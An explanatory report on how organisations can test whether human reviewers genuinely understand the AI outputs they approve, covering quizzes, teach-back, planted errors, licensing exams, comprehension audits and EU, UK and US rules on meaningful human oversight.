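Imagine that the bank's software asks five questions with two possible answers each, such as "Would the model have approved this application with two more years of credit history?" The officer must get four right. A person who guesses has 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and six of them contain at least four right answers, so she passes 6/32 of the time, or 19%. In general, someone who answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets at least *m* out of *n* right with probability

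P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right.

| Quiz | A guesser passes | Someone who is right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 two-choice questions, 4 needed | 19% | 74% |
| 20 two-choice questions, 15 needed | 2% | 80% |
| 5 four-choice questions, 4 needed | 1.6% | 74% |

Suppose 30 of the bank's 100 officers guess and the other 70 are right 80% of the time. About 52 of the 70 and 6 of the guessers pass the five-question quiz, so about one in ten of the officers who pass is guessing. With 20 questions, it is about one in 90. Of the 70 officers who understand, about 18 fail the short quiz and 14 fail the long one.

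At half a minute per question, the longer, 20-question quiz takes ten minutes, so an officer who confirms 40 verdicts a day would spend almost seven hours on quizzes. Suppose the quiz makes her look harder, so that she catches 5 percentage points more of the wrong verdicts. If one verdict in five is wrong, she catches one more per 100 quizzes, or about 17 hours of work. If one in 200 is wrong, she catches one more per 4,000 quizzes, or about 670 hours, which few loans would justify.

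Improving the questions can make a test shorter. Five questions with four options each screen out guessers as well as 20 questions with two options. The advantage shrinks if some options are obviously wrong, because an officer who can rule out two of the four has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Programmers have already built quizzes of this kind. *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*, by the programmer dkamm, announces a tool that has a language model write a quiz about a proposed code change and blocks the change until the person passes. The tool, *PR Quiz*, allows three attempts by default and can be set to allow unlimited attempts. If each question had two options and the attempts were independent, three attempts at the five-question quiz would raise a guesser's chance of passing from 19% to 46%. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes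 a similar tool, Commit Comprehension Gate. Its developer argues that automated checks catch bad style and broken features, but nothing catches a developer who never understood the code.

Both tools build their questions from the change, so a similar quiz for an officer would cover only what the model considered. For instance, a quiz on the baker's rejection would probably not mention his supply contract, which the model left out. The language model that writes the quiz could also misread the change and mark correct answers wrong.

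### What a careful quiz found

An experiment with programmers shows how a quiz can reveal a lack of understanding that the finished work hides. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers wrote two short programs using Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. One program was a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half the developers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full correct code for both programs. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, tested whether people could find errors, read code and explain the library's main concepts. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the developers knew that a quiz would follow.

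The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = .010). Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster (p = .39). It finished more of the work but understood less of it. Everyone in the AI group completed both programs, while four of the 26 people working alone ran out of time on the second.

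Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
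| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. Curious people may both ask more and learn more. The table does show that a group's average describes individuals poorly. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the AI group would outscore a random member of the other group about 30% of the time, so a manager who knew only that a developer had used AI could not tell whether she understood the library.

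The quiz measured what people had learned about a library, which is closer to general competence than to understanding one output. Developing it also took far more work than anyone could put into a quiz before each approval. Shen and Tamkin went through five versions, checking among other things that each question was related to the total score. In one pilot, participants scrolled between questions and worked out answers from code shown elsewhere in the quiz, so Shen and Tamkin split the questions across several pages. A bank could refine a quiz on lending policy in the same way, but not a quiz about the baker's application, because only one officer will ever take it.

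### Explaining the output back

An officer who has to explain the rejection in her own words can't pass by guessing. Doctors and nurses use this method, known as teach-back, to check whether a patient understands a treatment before consenting to it. The patient describes the procedure and its risks, and the clinician corrects any mistakes and asks again.

Asking patients to repeat information back seems to help them understand it, but the gains can be small. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Aaron Fink and colleagues studied several hundred patients at American veterans' hospitals. All of them went through the usual computer-based consent process, and some also had to repeat the information back. Those patients scored about 71% on a comprehension test, compared with about 68% for the others. Some other trials of the method corrected patients' mistakes and then asked the same questions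 again, so patients may have memorised the answers.

Teach-back fits medical consent better than it fits the review of AI outputs. The clinician knows what the operation involves and can tell whether the patient has described it correctly. Somebody can check the officer's account of the rejection only if they know why the model rejected the baker, and the explanation on the screen may not give the real reason. The officer also has to judge whether the verdict is right, while the patient doesn't have to judge whether the surgeon has chosen the right operation.

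To test the officer's judgement, the bank could instead ask her what would have to be true for the verdict to be wrong, and what she looked at to rule that out. This question is harder to answer by paraphrasing the explanation, and a supervisor can check her answer against the file. If she says that she compared the income figure with the bank statements, for example, the supervisor can check whether she did.

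### Planted errors in a live queue

Quizzes and explanations interrupt the work. A bank could instead slip known errors into the officer's normal queue and see whether she catches them. Airports use a similar system, called threat image projection, to test security screeners. It adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and after the screener responds, it tells them the threat was not real. The airport gets a running record of what each screener catches during ordinary shifts.

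Such a record needs to be long. Suppose an officer catches all ten of the wrong verdicts that the bank has planted. If her true miss rate is *r*, the chance of no misses in *n* planted errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 26%, she would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard the bank can't rule out that she misses one error in four. To bring the limit down to *r*, she must catch every one of

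*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*)

planted errors, rounded up.

| Planted errors, all caught | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an officer misses one, she needs to catch 92 of 93 to show a miss rate below 5%. Most officers will miss several. An officer who catches eight out of ten could have a true catch rate between 44% and 97%.

If the officer reviews 40 verdicts a day and the bank plants one error in every 50, it takes about 15 working weeks to test her on 59 errors. By then the vendor may have updated the model. The 59 errors must also cover the kinds of mistake the model makes, since catching 59 mistyped incomes is no evidence that she would catch a wrongly classified business. The bank must also count the correct verdicts she rejects, because an officer who rejected every verdict would catch all 59 errors.

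Planting errors to test a reviewer makes errors more common in her work. If the model is wrong once in 200 verdicts, planting one error in every 50 makes errors about five times as common. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so her measured miss rate is probably lower than it would be without planting. The lower miss rate is an advantage as long as the bank keeps planting errors. A bigger practical problem is that the bank has to stop every planted verdict from reaching a customer.

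Planted errors are the best evidence of whether an officer stays alert in her real job, which neither an exam nor a laboratory study can show. But the baker's file was not one of them, so they are evidence about her general competence and don't show whether she understood that file.

### Licences and a minimum level of understanding

Some industries test competence with exams that people must pass before they start work and keep passing afterwards. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator needs a licence for a particular plant. Operators must pass a written exam and an operating test that includes a simulator to get the licence, then an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years to keep it. Pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large airliner they fly, and the practical test includes spoken questions as well as flying. Airlines then retest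 their pilots regularly.

These licences cover a particular person using a particular system, which is close to what the bank needs to know about its officers. The exams are expensive, but each one covers thousands of decisions. They also include emergencies, which are too rare in normal work to judge how people handle them.

The approach depends on the system staying roughly the same between exams. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that complex AI systems change how they decide as their data changes, while people's understanding often stays the same. A nuclear plant's core design doesn't change overnight, but the bank's model may change with every update. The bank could retest officers after each major update, at least on the types of application it affected.

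Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to define what such an exam should require. They propose a minimum level of understanding, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", below which a person can still click approve but can no longer oversee the system. It consists of three abilities, and a person who lacks one can't make up for it with the others. A loan officer would have to be able to find unsupported steps or contradictions in a verdict, rebuild the reasoning behind it without the AI and under time pressure, and recognise when evidence is missing and she should pass the case on. Lin and colleagues want employers to check these abilities occasionally, without AI assistance. They suggest, for example, having software developers diagnose a deliberately inserted bug and doctors review patient charts that contain planted errors.

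The threshold is much lower than being able to do the whole job by hand. Developers, for example, should be able to reason about how a program might fail, but they needn't memorise a programming language's grammar. If a reviewer falls below the threshold, the employer should redesign the work, narrow the reviewer's role or give the responsibility to someone else. Lin and colleagues argue that nobody should be blamed for outputs they cannot realistically check.

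*Position* is an argument without test data, and it sets no pass mark. Its most distinctive claim is that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding drops far enough. This could be true of emergencies, where a person either can or can't work out what has gone wrong. But the results in earlier sections suggest a more gradual decline, with people catching half of one type of error and a third of another. If the decline is gradual, the bank would have to set its own pass mark by deciding how many missed errors to tolerate.

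Lin and colleagues add that a reviewer may be suitably sceptical of the AI today while losing her ability to take over from it. An exam could detect that loss, but an officer with a valid licence could still have approved the baker's rejection without properly checking it.

### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a procedure that comes closer to testing whether people understood a particular piece of work. The procedure is designed for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where AI now writes most of the code. In the paper's survey of 2,135 open-source code collections, human reviewers left about half as many comments per thousand lines in June 2026 as in early 2024. Comments also fell sharply on code with no detectable AI involvement, though AI may have been involved in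 some of it without leaving a trace.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes, and question them as examiners question a doctoral student. The contributors may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood at the time.

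The required depth depends on the subject.

| Depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | How the work is designed, how the software behaves, and what process the team followed |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands how large AI models work. Bodkin and colleagues ask people to understand what they themselves built and how they tested it, but not what the whole field doesn't know.

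Auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The company must pause any release that depends on the failed work, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have verified the fix. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The contributors can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold.

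The paper gives an invented example of how a gap might be found. A team has built software, about 70% of it written by AI, that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team lead describes the design well and says that the ranking excludes any test run that stops early. The auditor asks to see where this happens. A colleague checks the code and finds that incomplete runs receive a partial score, with missing values filled in from the typical completed run. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones, and nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though every code change had passed its automated tests and had a human reviewer.

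In another invented example, an engineer reran a test that had given a strange result and used the second result, though he couldn't justify throwing out the first. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because he knew what he had done and could discuss its weakness once the auditor raised it. The audit tests whether people understand their work, so a pass doesn't mean the work is right. A bank that wanted to protect the baker would also need to test whether the work is right.

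Because auditors can't examine everything, Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen contributions they would need to examine to find at least one failure. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one with probability *P*, the auditors need

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*),

which is the formula for planted errors again, with *P* = 0.95 there.

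| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that a team that doesn't understand its work always fails its audit. If auditors detected only 70% of such teams, they would need 24 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of catching at least one when a quarter of contributions should fail.

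If 17 audited contributions all pass, the company has good evidence that loss of understanding isn't widespread. It has no direct evidence about the contributions that nobody audited, which might number in the hundreds. Even for an audited contribution, the finding is about the team, because the standard requires only that at least one person can answer each important question. A team could pass even if one member understood nothing.

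Bodkin and colleagues published the procedure in October 2026, before anyone had tried it, and they say their grading criteria are immature. They propose a three-month pilot with two auditors and at least 22 audits. They expect it to take about 1,000 hours from the auditors, or about 45 per audit, and 150 hours from the company. They would check whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time.

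They also admit that if the pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether everyone understood the work or the audit was bad at detecting people who didn't. One way to find out would be to audit some people on work they had only skimmed. If those people passed too, the audit would have failed a basic test of validity.

The audit may improve even the approvals that nobody examines. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred to automation less. If that holds here, the officer who knows that someone may question her about any of this week's approvals will read them all more carefully.

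### Cheating, cramming and fluent answers

People can have an AI answer the questions, and experience suggests that many will. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning, and some used it for the quiz too. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem only by moving to a platform where they could record people's screens. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) explains that in university mathematics, a correct answer used to be evidence of a student's competence because only a competent student could produce it. When the student and an AI may have produced it together, the examiner needs other evidence of what the student contributed.

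Supervised tests and spoken exams largely deal with this, but an unsupervised quiz on the officer's own computer doesn't. The bank could record its officers' screens, though that would intrude on their privacy and lose some of their goodwill. It could also keep the quiz to prompt honest officers to look again, without treating a pass as proof of understanding.

Cramming doesn't undermine a test given before approval. An officer who studies the baker's file for ten minutes because she expects a quiz has understood it by the time she approves it, which is what the bank wanted. Cramming does undermine a test given after approval, because she can learn then what she should have known earlier, so comprehension audits give short notice and ask for records from the time of the approval. It also weakens a periodic exam if she forgets everything within a month, though more frequent and less predictable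 exams would help.

Officers may also learn to pass the test without gaining the understanding it is meant to measure. Osano mentions that mathematics students routinely learn to recite the formal definition of a limit without being able to use it to decide anything. Lin and colleagues expect that if prompts ask people to justify an approval, everybody will end up typing the same few words out of habit. They suggest asking questions specific to the case, and asking them only sometimes. Follow-up questions also help. The team in the invented audit gave good answers about their design but were caught out when asked, "Can you show me?"

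An examiner may mistake fluency for understanding or nervousness for ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and language, and to repeat each answer in their own words so that the contributor can correct them. They also say failed audits should not affect performance reviews, since people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know. Nobody has shown that following these sensible rules makes auditors grade more accurately. Agreement between two auditors in the proposed pilot wouldn't show this either, because the same confident speaker could impress both.

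### Delay

Tests slow reviewers down when they already have too much to review. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, now involve an AI agent, and one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. A ten-minute quiz on each session would take two hours. Some reviewers already cope by narrowing their reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of the developers who answered a question about coping strategies said they had started focusing on the most important concerns in each change, 38% said they left out minor comments, and only 34% said they were giving reviews more time.

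The usual reply is to test less often. Lin and colleagues would add steps only when a case is new, uncertain or important, and Bodkin and colleagues audit a sample. This saves time, but a quiz on one file in 20 gives no direct evidence that the officer understood the other 19. A bank that wants evidence that its officers understood every output they approved has to test them every time or have them approve fewer outputs.

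A test adds less time to a review when answering it is part of the work. The question "Which bank statement shows the income figure that the model used?" takes the officer a minute or two to answer and requires a check she should be doing anyway. A question about how the model weighs education would take as long but wouldn't help her check the verdict.

### Could checking the result replace understanding?

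If the officer's purpose is to stop wrong verdicts, perhaps she only needs to check them, whether or not she could pass a quiz. A student who can't work out an integral can still check someone else's answer by differentiating it, and anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it.

Osano accepts this for some tasks. He argues that some checking takes little effort and has a clear end point, while other checking demands nearly as much skill as doing the work. The difficult kind involves modelling assumptions and interpretation, as when an officer must decide whether it was reasonable to treat the baker's seasonal income as unstable. His rule for students is to delegate to AI only as much as they can verify independently. Under that rule, the bank would let an officer confirm verdicts whose grounds she can check and pass the others to someone who can check them.

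A reviewer also needs some understanding to know what to check. In the invented audit, the team could easily have tested what happened to a run that stopped early, but they didn't because they believed the software excluded such runs. Rahman and colleagues make a similar point about AI-written code. In their view, the main difficulty for reviewers is deciding whether the available evidence makes the code trustworthy enough to accept, which goes beyond finding out whether it works.

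Another AI could check the output. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI reviewers as an extra safeguard but not as a substitute for human understanding, because nobody has yet proved that such checks are adequate. Their argument is strongest for the development of powerful AI systems, where an undetected mistake could be very harmful. It is weaker for small loans, where a bank could compare the AI's record with its loan officers' on cases with known answers and use whichever is better.

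When the bank can list every check that matters for a type of application, an officer who does them all has protected the applicant, even if she would fail a quiz about the model. A record of the documents she opened and the figures she compared would then be better evidence about the baker's file than four right answers out of five. But the bank can't list checks for problems it hasn't foreseen. The baker's supply contract was one of these, and an officer needed to know how bakeries earn their money to see that it mattered.

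## What do laws and official guidance ask of reviewers, and would a user study meet it?

The bank's auditor wanted to know whether the officer understood the baker's file. A regulator or a court may ask a different question, because each law specifies who must understand what, who must show it and what evidence counts. The officer's work falls under the European Union's AI Act and under data-protection law. American rules on medical software are a useful comparison, because the US regulator already accepts user tests as evidence.

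### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk, so the bank's model would qualify. The Act calls the software vendor the "provider" and the bank the "deployer", and gives them separate duties.

Article 14 is addressed mainly to the vendor, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The vendor must also supply it so that overseers "are enabled", "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 is addressed to the bank. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary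 competence, training and authority" and the necessary support.

Neither article requires anyone to show that the officer understood the baker's rejection. The vendor meets Article 14 by building software that a suitable officer could understand. Similarly, a hospital can help patients understand an operation by printing its consent forms in plain language, but it has to ask a patient questions to find out whether she understands.

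The requirement on automation bias is even weaker, because overseers need only be enabled to "remain aware" of it. An officer can know that people over-rely on AI and still do so herself. The provider must enable this awareness, and Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The bank decides how many verdicts the officer must confirm each day, which may matter more than the vendor's screen design.

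Before the system goes on the market, the vendor must also assess whether it complies, write the technical documentation and declare conformity, as the legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. For some systems an outside body does the assessment, but a vendor of credit-scoring software can do its own. A bank that uses such software must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and, as part of that assessment, describe how it will carry out human oversight. The Commission has been consulting on a questionnaire for this assessment.

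None of these duties binds the bank or its vendor yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other stand-alone uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

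One reason for the delay was missing standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard for high-risk systems exists so far, covering quality management.

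The standard on human oversight is still a draft, which the German standards body DIN published for comment in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the second clause stays in the final version, vendors may have to measure over-reliance as well as warn about it, though the test could be anything from a full experiment to a short exercise with a few staff. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it would give less guidance on what the bank must show about its own officers.

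### Checklists and tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall between two extremes. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been told about her tendency to overtrust AI, that she has had adequate training and that there is a stop button. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

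The bank's officers could meet every item on that checklist and still catch only 2 of 20 wrong verdicts. Langer and colleagues accept that oversight may pass a checklist without working, but they also see serious problems with testing. Tests need people trained in experimental methods, results from one setting may not carry over to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a model update or a change of staff. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. Small firms may not be able to afford testing. Without testable standards, though, a company can defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

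One proposal is to combine checklists with tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This saves money but puts the tests in the wrong places. An auditor can already see from a messy checklist that something is wrong, but may miss officers who approve everything if their checklist is clean.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, whether or not explanations help them do it. To test compliance, the vendor needs to measure how many wrong verdicts people catch with the tool as it stands, which could take a much smaller study than measuring the effect of explanations. If 30 officers each review a set of files containing 20 known errors, and their catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average catch rate is accurate to within about 7 points.

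It is harder to decide whether the result is good enough. Suppose the officers catch 55% of the errors. The Act sets no minimum, and the right one depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a missed error does. Louise Yorke (2026) analysed 37 British and EU documents on checking AI used in public services in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*. She found that the EU requires providers to do substantial testing but leaves them important choices about what to measure and what results to accept.

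Yorke also ran an experiment that shows how much such choices matter. She had a language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics using eight reasonable setups, whose accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. She then applied the same rule to every setup, sending an output to a human if the model's score for it fell below 0.99. Depending on the setup, the rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs to a reviewer. The score was not a reliable measure of confidence, and in some setups it came from a point in the text before the final answer. A bank that promised to have an officer check every doubtful verdict could therefore keep that promise while sending her almost no verdicts or far too many.

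Of the official documents, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) comes closest to asking for tests of reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote it for the EU institutions it oversees. The checklist includes measuring how many errors operators detect and how often they override the system, periodically testing their decisions without the system's support, and regularly inserting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also includes a maximum workload per shift and a review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes. An institution that did all this would learn far more about its reviewers than it could from the user studies in this report. But the EDPS offers the list for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance tool.

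### When does a person count as having decided?

Having a human reviewer does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm this, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Under data-protection law, however, having a reviewer can determine which rules apply.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a standard example. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards, including the right to have a person step in and the right to contest the decision. If the officer genuinely reviews the baker's application, Article 22 doesn't apply, so the bank has a good reason to claim that the review is genuine.

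The guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, which European regulators adopted in 2018, say that human oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so the guidelines tell them to record how far people are involved in a decision, and at what stage.

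Courts have looked at how the review works in practice. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the human role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those staff had.

In the same year the EU Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The agency argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A decision can therefore still fall under Article 22 when an employee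 has the final say, if she nearly always follows the score.

The Court's test concerns influence, which a bank could measure with an experiment. It would show several officers the same old applications, marking each one "reject" for some officers, chosen at random, and "approve" for the rest. If officers rejected 85% of the files marked "reject" and 20% of the same files marked "approve", the verdict would have moved their rejection rate by 65 percentage points, and it would be hard to claim that they decide for themselves. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the claim would be much stronger. Some influence is reasonable, since a good model's verdict is evidence about the applicant, and the Court gave no number for "strongly". The experiment would not show whether the officer looked properly at the baker's file. For that, the bank would need a record of what she opened and why she agreed.

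In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions are easier to justify than in the EU, but the person affected must be told about the decision and be able to challenge it and get a human to intervene.

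The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider all the available data and take other factors into account. They need training to understand the system's limits and anticipate when it may mislead them, and they should be able to give meaningful reasons for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one. The office also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. It has been reviewing the guidance since the new Act.

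That last test sensibly has two parts, because a high rate of agreement proves little by itself, as with the permission requests in Claude Code. To show that an officer's agreement is genuine, the bank needs her reasons in individual cases or her results on planted errors. A published experiment on officers elsewhere wouldn't help.

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a person affected by an automated decision must be able to understand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the customer can understand, and that handing over a complex formula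 is not enough. The Court suggested that the company could meet this requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

A user study could fairly test whether customers understand this kind of explanation. The participants would have to resemble the bank's customers, and the questions would have to include some that the explanation can't answer, because the lay people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed inferred a good deal that wasn't in the explanations. The company has to examine its model separately to establish whether the explanation truthfully reports the procedure the company applied.

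### Medical software in the United States

Since 2016, American law has excluded software that gives recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that meets all the conditions needs no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

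The FDA revised its guidance on this rule in January 2026. To meet the condition, developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it arrives at recommendations and what data and studies support it. The software should also point out anything unusual about a particular patient's case, such as missing data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because clinicians would have no time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify either, so the chest X-ray model that misled clinicians in the JAMA trial would have been a device regardless of how good its heatmaps were.

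As in the AI Act, the condition concerns what the software makes possible. The developer judges whether it is met, usually without asking the FDA, and doesn't have to test whether any clinician can review the basis. A user study would be the natural way to test this. Researchers would show clinicians recommendations with and without the stated basis, including some that are wrong for a reason the basis reveals, and count how many of the wrong ones the clinicians reject.

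For software and equipment that do count as devices, the FDA has long accepted tests on users. Its 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, describes a validation test for devices where a mistake in use could cause serious harm. The participants must represent the real users, work with the final design under realistic conditions and perform every critical task. A task is critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm, as setting the dose on an infusion pump might. Testers watch for mistakes and near misses, ask questions to check necessary knowledge that participants can't demonstrate by using the device, and interview them about what went wrong.

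The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. It cites research in which groups of 15 found, on average, 97% of the problems with a piece of software, and never fewer than 90%. It sets no pass rate. The manufacturer has to trace each serious mistake to its cause and show that any remaining risk is acceptable and that a better design couldn't reduce it further. One participant who sets a dangerous dose because two buttons look alike could force a redesign, while several harmless slips might not.

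A test of 15 people is good at exposing common problems. A mistake that one user in ten makes will show up at least once in 79% of such tests, but one that a user in a hundred makes will show up in only 14%. Even if nobody in the test makes a given mistake, the true rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If the critical task were to reject a wrong AI output and nine of the 15 did so, the true share of users who would reject it could be between about a third and five sixths.

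Makers of software that helps doctors read scans often run a different kind of study, in which the same doctors read the same images with and without the software. In a fairly typical example, published in *Radiology* in 2019, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues tested Transpara, a commercial program for mammograms. Fourteen radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of which showed cancer. The researchers measured how often a radiologist would rate a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. The figure rose from 87% to 89% with the software. The gain was statistically significant, which is roughly what counts as a pass in such studies.

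This tests sensitivity, so a radiologist couldn't improve her score just by objecting more readily. But cancers made up 42% of the cases, compared with well under 1% in screening. The study also compared results with and without the software, so it doesn't show whether any explanation the software gave was useful.

| Rule | Who must show compliance | Evidence now usual | What a user study could show |
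|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The vendor | Design documents and its own assessment | How many wrong outputs typical reviewers catch with the tool |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The bank | Training records, job descriptions | Whether its officers are competent, if they are the ones tested |
| Data protection: meaningful involvement | The bank | Records of who reviewed what, with what authority | How strongly the verdict sways officers, but not what happened in one case |
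| Data protection: right to an explanation | The company that made the automated decision | The explanation it gave | Whether customers understand that kind of explanation |
| US exemption for clinical software | The developer, if the FDA asks | Descriptions of the software's basis | Whether clinicians can use the basis to reject bad advice |
| FDA human-factors validation | The manufacturer | Tests with 15 or more users per group | Whether users make serious mistakes in critical tasks |

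### Do these rules ask for something people can't do?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks most rules of this kind rest on a mistake. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and others require meaningful oversight, for instance by demanding explanations.

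Green first argues that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations don't reliably help. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the presence of a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable. The reviewer, rather than the vendor or the agency, takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. If the bank's officer confirms the baker's rejection after a 20-second look, the bank can say that a person decided.

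The experiments in this report largely support the first objection, at least for people who are shown a verdict and asked to confirm it. But they don't show that nobody can oversee an algorithm. The child-welfare staff whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied did better, and they could check the algorithm's output against the caller's account. Green's claim is strongest when reviewers have little information beyond what the model uses.

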